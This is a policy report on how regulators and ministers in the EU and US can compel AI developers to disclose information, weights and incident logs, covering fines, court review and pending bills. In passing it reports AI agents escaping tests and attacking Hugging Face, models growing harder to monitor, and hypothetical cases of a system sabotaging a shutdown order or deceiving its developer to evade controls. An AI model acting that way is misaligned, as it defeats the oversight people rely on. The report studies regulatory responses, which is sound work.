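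Before appointing an expert, the Commission considers whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider. It also considers whether the Commission has hired the expert before, and whether the expert has had a contract with the provider concerned, or with any other, in at least the previous 12 months. None of these factors automatically disqualifies an expert, because such a rule would exclude many of the best candidates. For example, METR and Redwood Research investigated the July attack at OpenAI's request, and the Commission would have to look at any contract behind that work before appointing either.

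A provider can object in writing to an expert but cannot veto the appointment. The objection is grounds for ending the appointment only if the provider proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the criteria.

### Fines, preliminary findings and the file

Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request for information, answers it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly, or denies access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. It also gives a lower cap of 1% for refusing information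 or access, but the official text contains only the 3% cap.

A developer that valued its weights highly enough might choose to pay a fine rather than disclose them. Under competition law, the Commission can add a daily penalty until a company complies. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions periodic penalty payments, but it sets no rate for them and does not list them among the Commission's powers. Article 92 does not let officials enter a provider's building and take the files.

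Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to answer in no more than 50 pages, plus annexes, and the Commission may disregard anything that arrives late. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 sets a minimum time for answering the original demand, though the Commission can extend a deadline if the provider gives good reasons before it expires.

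A provider can see the Commission's file only after it has received the preliminary findings, so when it is deciding whether to contest a request, it has only the request itself. Once it gets access, it receives the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets blacked out. Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the unredacted file, but they may not share its contents with the provider. The Commission's internal documents and its correspondence with national authorities stay closed to everyone. A provider that suspected a request was retaliation, as Media Matters did in its dispute with the FTC, would therefore be unlikely to find evidence of it in the file.

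These rules also affect developers that are not under investigation. Anthropic's documents could become part of a case against OpenAI, for instance, and OpenAI's outside lawyers could then read them. The regulation treats a company that supplied documents voluntarily as having agreed to this access. If a company does not identify its business secrets when asked, the Commission may assume there are none.

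### The powers in use

So far the Commission has used only the power to request information. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about their summer incidents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

On 6 November the office sent both companies further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. The office asked how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected.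 According to Uuk, it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. If a company doesn't know what its agents did, more questions may not produce the answer, but examining its systems might.

In early December, the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing their replies. The Commission can demand information or access without opening proceedings, which are a step towards a fine.

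OpenAI and Anthropic may have grounds to dispute the Commission's legal power to request information. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers think the Act does not cover them. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources instead suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment.

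The Act supports arguments on both sides. Its exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which might describe an agent attacking a live website. But the Act defines that phrase as testing a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended the attack. An independent authoriser would have had to decide whether the exemption applied before the requests went out. Instead, the Commission decided the question in its own favour. Because both companies have replied, a court may not consider it until one of them challenges a fine.

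### Inspections without a warrant

The closest precedent is competition law, where the Commission inspects companies' offices by its own decision. In March 2011 its officials visited Deutsche Bahn, the German state railway, to look for evidence about the price of electricity for trains. They came across papers about a separate suspicion involving freight terminals, which the Commission used to order two more inspections. Deutsche Bahn argued that the inspections were unlawful because no judge had approved them.

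The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (C-583/13 P, 2015) that the Commission did not need a judge's prior approval to inspect a company, because the EU courts could review the inspection decision afterwards in both law and fact. The lower court had pointed to other safeguards. The Commission must explain its decision, its officials cannot force their way in, and national authorities become involved if the company resists.

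Even so, the railway won part of its case. The Court annulled the second and third inspections because, before the first visit, the Commission had told its inspectors about the terminals, which the first decision did not cover. Later review did find a real abuse, but it took four years.

The Court of Justice drew on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which has decided several cases on company inspections without a warrant. A company cannot sue the Commission in Strasbourg because the EU has not joined the European Convention on Human Rights, but the EU courts follow the Strasbourg court's judgments closely when they interpret the EU's own right to privacy.

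In *Société Colas Est and Others v. France* (2002), French officials investigating road builders visited 56 companies on the same day in 1985 and seized several thousand documents. The officials alone decided the number, length and scope of the inspections. The European Court of Human Rights held that a company's offices have some of the protection that a home has, and that such wide powers, without a judge's warrant, violated that protection.

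*Delta Pekárny v. Czech Republic* (2014) clarified when later court review can make up for the lack of a warrant. Czech officials had inspected a bakery company that they suspected of fixing the price of bread, and the competition authority had fined it for not letting them examine some of its correspondence. The company went to court, but the Czech judges reviewed only the fine, not the facts that had led the authority to inspect or whether the inspection was necessary. The Strasbourg court found a violation by four votes to three. A right to sue afterwards is enough only if the judges also examine the reasons for the intrusion and can put things right.

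These cases apply less closely to general-purpose models, for which the Commission demands access and the provider must grant it. This is less intrusive than an unannounced visit by officials who can search the premises. For AI systems that it supervises directly, including those that a company builds on its own model, the Commission can also inspect premises and interview people, according to Mondaq. The case law applies almost unchanged to these powers.

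A provider has about two months to ask the General Court, the lower EU court, to annul a binding demand. It can argue, for example, that the Commission lacked the power, gave inadequate reasons or asked for too much. In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice annulled a long demand for information that the Commission had sent to a cement maker in 2011, because the reasons were too vague for the company to know what the Commission suspected. By then the company had answered the demand, and the Commission had closed the investigation without finding an infringement.

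Going to court does not suspend the Commission's demand, but the court's president can suspend it until the case is decided. Facebook used this procedure in 2020 against a request in a competition investigation that would have covered sensitive personal documents about its employees. The president of the General Court ordered that the Commission could have those documents only through a virtual data room, where a few officials would examine them with Facebook's lawyers present. Facebook later lost the main case, but it had already obtained this protection. An AI developer could ask for similar conditions before giving the Commission access to its model weights, although it would have to show that the harm was serious and urgent.

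### An expert body, or an investigator that also fines

The Commission's defenders can describe the system as supervision by specialists under full judicial control. In *Menarini Diagnostics v. Italy* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a competition authority could both investigate a company and fine it €6 million, because judges could then review the whole decision. The AI Act provides at least as much judicial control over fines, since the Court of Justice has "unlimited jurisdiction" to cancel, reduce or increase them. The Court has less power over demands for disclosure, which it can annul but not rewrite.

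It is harder to be confident about the Commission's expertise. The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that 38 more people would join, but Soares found that the Commission had only proposed these posts, which depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The unit that supervises the most advanced models had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelas povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. Its current head has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety.

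A small office can still know more about AI than a generalist judge, and the Scientific Panel adds to its expertise. But if the argument for letting the Commission approve its own demands rests on expertise, that argument is weaker when the office depends on outside experts to run the tests. At present the Commission can demand a model's weights without asking the panel. The argument would be stronger if the panel had to publish an opinion on whether such a demand was technically necessary.

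The other reading is that one institution, the Commission, writes the detailed rules, decides whether they apply, sends the demand, judges the answer and sets the fine. It is also a political body with other interests. It negotiates trade with the United States, whose president accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it fined Google €890 million in July. That pressure could stop the Commission from sending a needed demand as easily as a wish to look tough could lead it to send an unjustified one. The courts can correct only the second mistake, by annulling the demand.

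For documents and written answers, the argument for letting the Commission act without a warrant is the stronger one. The provider can read the request, ask for more time and sue, and a court can order the Commission to return or ignore what it should not have obtained. Access to weights with the provider's logging switched off is much harder to defend on the same grounds. *Delta Pekárny* accepts a search without a warrant only if a court can later review the facts, and here the Commission can switch off the logs a judge would need to establish them. Annulling the decision would also not undo a leak of the weights.

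Competition law makes an exception for especially private places, so Commission officials need a national judge's authorisation to search a director's home. The AI Act makes no such exception for any kind of access to a model.

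## Orders by ministers and presidents

The FTC and the European Commission demand information as regulators, under statutes that set out a procedure. A minister or president can instead order disclosure as the head of a department or government, usually with fewer steps and more direct accountability to voters. The clearest examples for AI are American. President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to make developers report on their models, and members of Congress have since proposed new powers for three cabinet secretaries, the nearest American equivalent of ministers.

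### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act lets a president influence private industry for "national defense". Congress passed it during the Korean War and has since widened that phrase to cover energy production, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. Section 705 allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", according to LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" for administering or enforcing the Act, so the president decides whether a demand meets that test.

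An executive order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, mostly used it for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defence. BIS last surveyed the American AI industry in 1994.

In Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, President Biden put the power to a new use by directing Commerce to require reports "on an ongoing basis" from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for the most advanced general-purpose models. The reports had to cover how the company trained its models and kept the training secure, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and how the models performed in red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The order did not require companies to hand over the weights themselves.

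Commerce announced on social media that by 29 January 2024 it had begun requiring reports, but it did not publish its questions. The public therefore knew that the government was compelling disclosure but not what it was asking for.

In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to make the arrangement regular. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) describes how it would have worked. A US company would have had to notify BIS every quarter if it planned a large enough training run in the next six months, or if it planned to build or buy a large enough computing cluster. BIS would then have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days, and could have followed up with "clarification questions" to answer within seven days.

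BIS would have had to ask about red-team results and the security of the weights, but its questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics. Although the duty to notify was a standing one, the questions were closer to individual orders, and the officials who wrote them would have decided their scope. A company that thought a follow-up question improper would have had a week to find a lawyer and go to court.

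Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI opposed compulsory reporting in principle. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer and secure handling of the replies. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation did oppose compulsory reporting, arguing that the Act is an emergency statute and should not support peacetime demands unrelated to defence production. President George H. W. Bush had raised a similar concern in 1992, when he warned that peacetime surveys under section 705 would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans".

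Bullock thought the legal objections weak, because the Act is very broadly worded and presidents of both parties had used it for purposes far from weapons production, such as supplying California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000–2001. He also pointed out that probably only a company subject to the rule could sue, and none seemed inclined to. No one did sue, so the courts, which were the only outside check on these demands, never reviewed them.

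### Revocation in January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, while the BIS rule was still only a proposal. Bullock had expected the reporting requirements to last "unless the next presidential administration decides to change course". Trump did not need a vote in Congress or a finding that the reports had stopped being useful to revoke the order.

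A president can revoke a power that rests only on a predecessor's order. The FTC's resolution on AI investigations, by contrast, has outlasted the commissioners who passed it. Section 705 survived the revocation, so a later president could have written a similar order, but BIS would have had to start again with new definitions and questions. The Act is also temporary. Congress's 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025, so any later use depends on another renewal.

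Easy revocation also lets a new president end a bad demand quickly. Orders that are easy to revoke suit a single survey better than the collection of incident data, because a regulator needs comparable reports over several years to tell whether incidents are becoming more common or more serious.

In June 2026 the Trump administration asked developers for early access to their models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, would test the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The programme was voluntary, so it did not involve compelled disclosure, although the White House had required reports from developers less than three years earlier.

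### Weights "on request"

A statute would last longer than an executive order. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed one on 29 September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, would create a seven-year testing programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons. It would cover any developer of a system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not become law. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

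A developer would have to provide "to the Secretary, on request, materials and information necessary to carry out the program". These "may include" the system's code, training data, model weights and detailed information about its training and architecture. Anyone who violated the requirement "shall be fined not less than $1,000,000 per day", and the bill sets no maximum. A developer that failed to comply also could not release its system, which would probably harm a company that depends on selling models more than the fine would.

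The bill's only test is the word "necessary", which the Secretary of Energy would apply. The bill does not require anyone else's approval, a written reason, a hearing or notice to Congress, and it provides no appeal. It also sets no rules for storing the weights, limiting who may see them or returning them after testing. The test is a weak limit because the programme's tasks are so broad, including developing options for government oversight of superintelligent AI, "including potential nationalization". The Secretary could argue that almost any information about a leading developer was necessary for that.

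The senators' bill would require Congress to approve, by joint resolution, any change the Secretary wanted to make to the definition of an advanced system, such as moving the threshold from 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But the Secretary alone could decide to take a copy of a company's model weights.

A developer could still sue under the general law on federal agencies and argue that the fine violates the rule in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* against penalties without a prior chance to object. The bill does not specify who imposes the fine or whether it accumulates during a lawsuit. If it did accumulate, a company that spent 60 days getting a ruling on a demand for its weights would risk at least $60 million. A court might uphold the bill by interpreting it to require a hearing, but Congress could more easily add that requirement itself.

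### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

No cabinet secretary has yet publicly ordered a developer to hand over its weights. But in June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used a different power against a single AI company, which is the best recent evidence of how authorisation by a minister works under pressure.

On the evening of 12 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that export controls now covered two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to deny all foreign nationals access to them, including its own employees, and by midnight it had disabled both models for all users, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific national security rationale. An essay in the Harvard Law Review described it as a "secret letter issued without warning", and the public could not read it until Bloomberg published it four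 days later.

Commerce appears to have used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence. As Lawfare explained, the requirement binds immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) criticised the government for giving the company "no due process", but allowed that the decision itself may have been right.

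Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on future releases and to "inform the US government of any malicious activity". By then the department had kept Anthropic's best products off the market for more than two weeks. A minister who controls something a company badly wants can therefore get disclosure without using a disclosure power. Because Anthropic's undertaking was formally voluntary, no one had to decide whether the government needed the information or how it would protect it.

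### Stop orders in the FRONTIER Act

Six weeks after the letter, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill with a much fuller procedure. Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk would have to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. These orders would not compel disclosure, but the bill shows how much procedure its drafters thought a secretary's decision needed when the stakes were high.

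The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary view of the risk. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If the Secretary decided there was no time for that, he would have to explain why in writing. The developer could then apply within ten days for a hearing. The Secretary, or a hearing officer he chose, would have to show the developer the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supported it. A decision would be due within 30 days. A provisional order would last at most 45 days.

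A final order would need a written statement of the facts and the main reasons. It would lapse after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. The Secretary would have to send Congress a copy of every order, provisional or final, within three days, and publish the final ones with any sensitive passages removed.

Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. A developer would then have to sue in the federal district court in Washington, DC, and could appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The order would stay in force unless the judge suspended it.

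If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse without making it final, no court could consider whether the facts had justified it. A company might lose up to 45 days of sales and could complain only to Congress. The FTC avoided a ruling in the Media Matters case in much the same way. But the bill does stop the Secretary from issuing a second provisional order on the same facts.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That might have blocked a letter like the one to Anthropic. But a Secretary could avoid this limit by giving a different reason, such as ordinary export policy, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

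### Audit material "upon request"

The same bill sets far fewer conditions on disclosure. It would make the largest developers hire licensed outside auditors, who could examine their unredacted records and systems. Under section 5(n), the developer and the auditor would have to give the Attorney General and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security access to the unredacted report "and supporting materials upon request". An official would not need to make a written finding, hold a hearing or tell Congress. The bill does not define supporting materials, so they might include incident logs, source code or anything else the auditor had relied on.

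The Under Secretary could also order an extra audit after a safety incident, and a developer that refused would face a fine of up to $1 million a day. To get the logs of an incident, the Under Secretary could therefore order an audit and then request the evidence behind it.

The bill's list of violations that carry a fine omits the duty in section 5(n), perhaps by oversight. If a developer refused a request, the Attorney General would probably have to ask a court for an injunction, and a judge would hear the company's objections before any penalty followed. An auditor would find it harder to refuse, because the Under Secretary must revoke the licence of an auditor that fails to meet its obligations. Officials who expected a developer to resist could ask its auditor for the same files, and the bill does not require anyone to tell the developer.

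The drafters seem to have put the procedure where the harm is easiest to see. A stop order can lose a developer customers within hours, while a request for files does it almost no harm unless the files leak. But a Secretary can lift a mistaken stop order, and nobody can recall leaked weights. In the drafters' defence, most requests would concern ordinary documents, and no supervisor could work if each one needed a hearing. The bill also exempts the material from freedom-of-information requests and tells the Under Secretary to write rules for submitting it securely. These are good reasons to let officials read a report on request, but weaker ones where the supporting materials include code or weights.

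In September, the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trahan published an outline of a revised version on 19 November, but the text of a new bill was still unpublished a week later. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

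### The AI Kill Switch Act

A third bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, would give similar powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Secretary could order a company to slow down or shut down an AI system after deciding that a serious incident had occurred, such as a system sabotaging an instruction to turn it off. The Secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto the order.

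The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, but the bill does not require it to hand them over at that point. Officials would then check that the company had obeyed, including by inspecting its premises. The Secretary could also issue subpoenas for testimony and documents without anyone else's approval, whether or not there was an emergency.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider a shutdown order, and the request would count as denied if the Secretary did not reply within five days. It could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. These provisions would not apply to subpoenas, although the Secretary would have to hold a hearing before fining a company for ignoring one. The maximum fine would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

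The bill might not cover the attack on Hugging Face that preceded it, because it excludes anything that happens in "structured testing" and the attack began in an internal OpenAI test, as Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) points out. The European Commission faces the same difficulty with the AI Act. In late November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-ranking post, wanted it passed before the new Congress meets in January.

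### The case for a minister

A minister can act fast. Lutnick's letter took two powerful models out of use in one evening. An agency that had to consult the public first, or persuade several commissioners, would have taken longer. If a government learned that thieves were about to copy a model's weights, a few hours might matter.

As with FTC demands, speed matters less for disclosure once the company has to preserve the evidence. Presidential orders are also not always carried out quickly. After Executive Order 14110, the Commerce Department took about three months to begin requiring reports and almost a year to propose a rule.

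Ministers also see secret intelligence. If an agency intercepted messages showing that a foreign state had placed someone inside a developer, a consumer regulator would probably never see them. This seems to be part of the reason the AI Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to consult the Director of National Intelligence. An independent body can still check decisions that rely on secret intelligence. Canada's Federal Court, for example, already hears applications from the country's intelligence service in private. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could give Congress the sensitive part of his reasons in a classified annex, which partly solves the problem for legislators.

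The strongest argument for orders by ministers and presidents is that voters can punish a president who misjudges how much risk from AI the country should accept, but cannot remove a judge or a career official. The Supreme Court's majority relied on a version of this argument in *Trump v. Slaughter*. In parliamentary systems, the minister who signs an order can also face questions in the chamber soon afterwards. American cabinet secretaries do not sit in Congress, but its committees can summon them. Lau and colleagues report that the November 2026 midterm elections gave Democrats control of both houses from January, and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and their ties to the White House.

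Secret orders avoid this political check, as the FTC's nonpublic investigations mostly do. When Anthropic switched off its models, millions of people could notice at once. If Lutnick had instead ordered the company to copy its weights to a government server and keep the order secret, customers would not have noticed. The check is therefore weakest for the most sensitive kind of disclosure, unless a statute requires the minister to tell someone. Of the three bills, only the FRONTIER Act sets a deadline for telling Congress about an order, and the deadline does not apply to requests for audit material.

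### Pressure, favouritism and the government as customer

Ministers have interests that a judge or an independent commissioner would not usually have. The Commerce Secretary both promotes and regulates American business, and companies lobby him. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Secretary Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on exports of the company's chips, according to Lau and colleagues. The investigation has not established that they did. But Nvidia sells chips to the companies that the Secretary could order to stop work under the FRONTIER Act. An Energy or Commerce Secretary with a stake in the industry could therefore have reasons to demand one developer's secrets but not its rival's.

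A power used against one named company can also worry its competitors. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic, objected to how the government was vetting users of the new models, saying that testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was troubled on rule-of-law grounds that so few facts about the June decision were public. Unless the government gives reasons, companies that suspect favouritism can't check whether they are right, and a minister who acted properly may struggle to reassure them.

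The government also buys these models. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department cancelled a $200 million contract with Anthropic because the company would not let it use the models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Mint's *'We'll begin restoring access tomorrow'*. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and made a deal with OpenAI for similar services. Nothing public shows that this dispute led to the June letter, which came from a different department. But the same president could dismiss both secretaries, so Anthropic had good reason to wonder whether the two were connected.

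A government department that has failed to buy a model on its own terms would find a power to demand the weights unusually tempting, because it could then run the model without the developer's conditions. S. 2938 would let the Energy Secretary demand weights for testing, but it would not stop the Energy Department from passing them to the Pentagon afterwards. The FRONTIER Act leaves a similar gap. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity, so the Secretary could not stop a model because of another department's lawful use of it. Congress could amend S. 2938 to limit use of the weights to testing, but the developer would then need someone outside the executive to check that the departments had complied.

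## Reporting duties that need no individual order

In the routes covered so far, an official picks a company and asks it for information. Under a standing duty, no official has to make that choice, because the statute itself authorises the disclosure and binds every company that fits its description.

A standing duty would have been little use to an official who wanted to punish Media Matters, because it applies equally to everyone. Legislators also vote on it in public, before it binds any company. But they have to judge necessity and proportionality in advance, for companies and accidents they have not seen, so they tend to require little. California and New York both require the date of an incident, the reasons it qualifies, whether it involved a model in internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. A regulator could not have reconstructed the July attack on Hugging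 Face from a report containing only this information.

### Three versions of the duty

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) imposes that state's reporting duty. New York's governor signed the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, still before the U.S. House of Representatives, would add a federal reporting duty alongside the Commerce Secretary's stop orders.

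All three cover anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Large developers have heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework and sending the regulator a quarterly summary of the risks from internal use.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | FRONTIER Act (federal bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Large" developer | Revenue over $500 million in the previous year | Same as California | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI |
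| Deadline for an incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to police or another suitable authority | Same as California | 24 hours, to law enforcement |
| Usual recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Maximum penalty for not reporting | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per day |

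The definitions of an incident differ more than the deadlines do. In California and New York, a developer must report the theft of model weights or the loss of control over a model only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model and used it quietly, the theft alone would not trigger the duty. Because the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, the most likely ground for a compulsory report under state law would be that a model had deceived its developer to evade its controls. The deception would also have to happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

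The FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition for both theft and loss of control. It would probably cover the July attack, although it does not define "loss of control".

A short deadline helps only once the developer has learned of a possible incident. In New York, the 72 hours begin when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. OpenAI took a week to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A regulator could argue that the company's logs already contained enough facts to support a reasonable belief, but a company that had not read its logs would reply that it had not yet learned those facts.

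Every developer above the computing threshold must report incidents to the two states, but only large developers can be fined for failing to report. For a smaller company, the duty therefore falls short of compelled disclosure, because these statutes impose no penalty for refusing. The FRONTIER Act would fine any developer it covers. California's maximum fine of $1 million is modest even for large developers, at less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that could have to pay it.

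Officials keep some influence over duties set by statute. In California, a developer can replace the quarterly schedule with another reasonable one by writing to the Office of Emergency Services, whereas New York's office would have to agree to the change. Under the federal bill, the Under Secretary could add questions to the incident form by regulation. He could also raise, but not lower, the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, so he could release companies from the duty but not extend it to new ones.

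A federal law might also displace the state ones. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for incident reporting, risk transparency and outside audits. Representative Trahan's November outline would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Someone would then have to decide, for example, whether a law with a longer deadline but stronger protection for employees who report danger was more protective.

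### The circular problem, and registration

A reporting duty is hard to enforce if the regulator does not know who should be reporting. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe a circular problem with models that companies use only in-house. A regulator normally establishes that the law covers a company before compelling disclosure. But coverage depends on facts such as how much computing power the company used for training, and the regulator may have no power to demand those facts until it has established coverage. Customers, journalists and rivals soon notice a model on public sale, but they may never see one that a company uses only for its own research.

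Under S. 2938, a Senate bill, the Energy Secretary could demand code, training data and weights "on request", but only from developers he knew about. A company could ignore the bill's programme for years, and he would find out only if an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

This point is stronger in practice than in law. Any agency must know which company to ask, but one with a general subpoena power can demand information before settling whether the law covers that company. In *Endicott Johnson Corp. v. Perkins* (1943), the Supreme Court let the Labor Secretary enforce a subpoena for a shoe manufacturer's payroll records without first proving that the wage law covered the plants. But neither state act gives its reporting office such a power, and the FRONTIER Act does not give one to the Under Secretary.

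Registration requires a company to identify itself without being ordered to. From January, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. The statement names the company, its New York offices, its main owners and three contacts, and the developer must renew it every two years. The state will publish a list of developers that have filed. After a hearing, it can fine a company $1,000 for each day without a statement. California has no register, while the FRONTIER Act would require annual renewal and set the fine at $10,000 a day.

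Even with a reporting duty, the regulator cannot see how much computing power an unregistered company has used. The company knows, however, and failing to report is itself a violation. The reports also give the regulator a list of companies to compare with information from chip suppliers, former employees or the press.

As Kwon and Casper point out, a register identifies developers without showing which models they run internally or how capable those models are. Registration also depends on revenue. An independent laboratory that raised several billion dollars, sold nothing and used its models only for research would not count as a large developer under any of the three texts, so it would not have to register or send quarterly summaries. It would still have to report incidents, but the circular problem is worst for this kind of company.

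California relies more on employees. If staff who work on catastrophic risk tell the attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger, or about a breach of the act, the developer may not punish them. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law.

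### Licensed private verifiers

Companies write the quarterly summaries themselves, and neither state's reporting office has an express power to inspect the evidence behind them. The FRONTIER Act would have licensed outside auditors, which it calls "independent verification organizations", inspect that evidence. Only a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one.

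The developer must give the verifier timely access to records, systems, staff and anything else "reasonably necessary" for its assessment. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier has another seven to say whether that is enough. If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the verifier must report again within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

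Formally, the verifier decides what it needs to see. But the developer has some control, because it chooses the verifier and may impose "reasonable security protocols" that are narrowly tailored to protect its secrets. For example, it might let the verifier examine weights only on the developer's premises. The verifier must describe any serious limit on its access in its report, and a developer that refuses access altogether risks a daily fine.

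The Under Secretary probably has more influence than either of them. A licence applicant must submit its methods, and the Under Secretary may approve it only after finding every part of the plan adequate. Verifiers and developers must then keep the material supporting each report for at least five years, so it would be available when officials asked for it. If the licensing rules required verifiers to collect full incident logs, officials could obtain those logs from any of the largest developers by asking, but if the rules let verifiers read logs on site and take notes, officials who asked the verifier would get only the notes.

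The same official would set the limits of access in advance, through licensing, and then use that access through individual requests. The licensing rules would at least go through public consultation and apply to every verifier, but the individual requests would not. Each request would be a self-authorised order, even though a private organisation had gathered the material.

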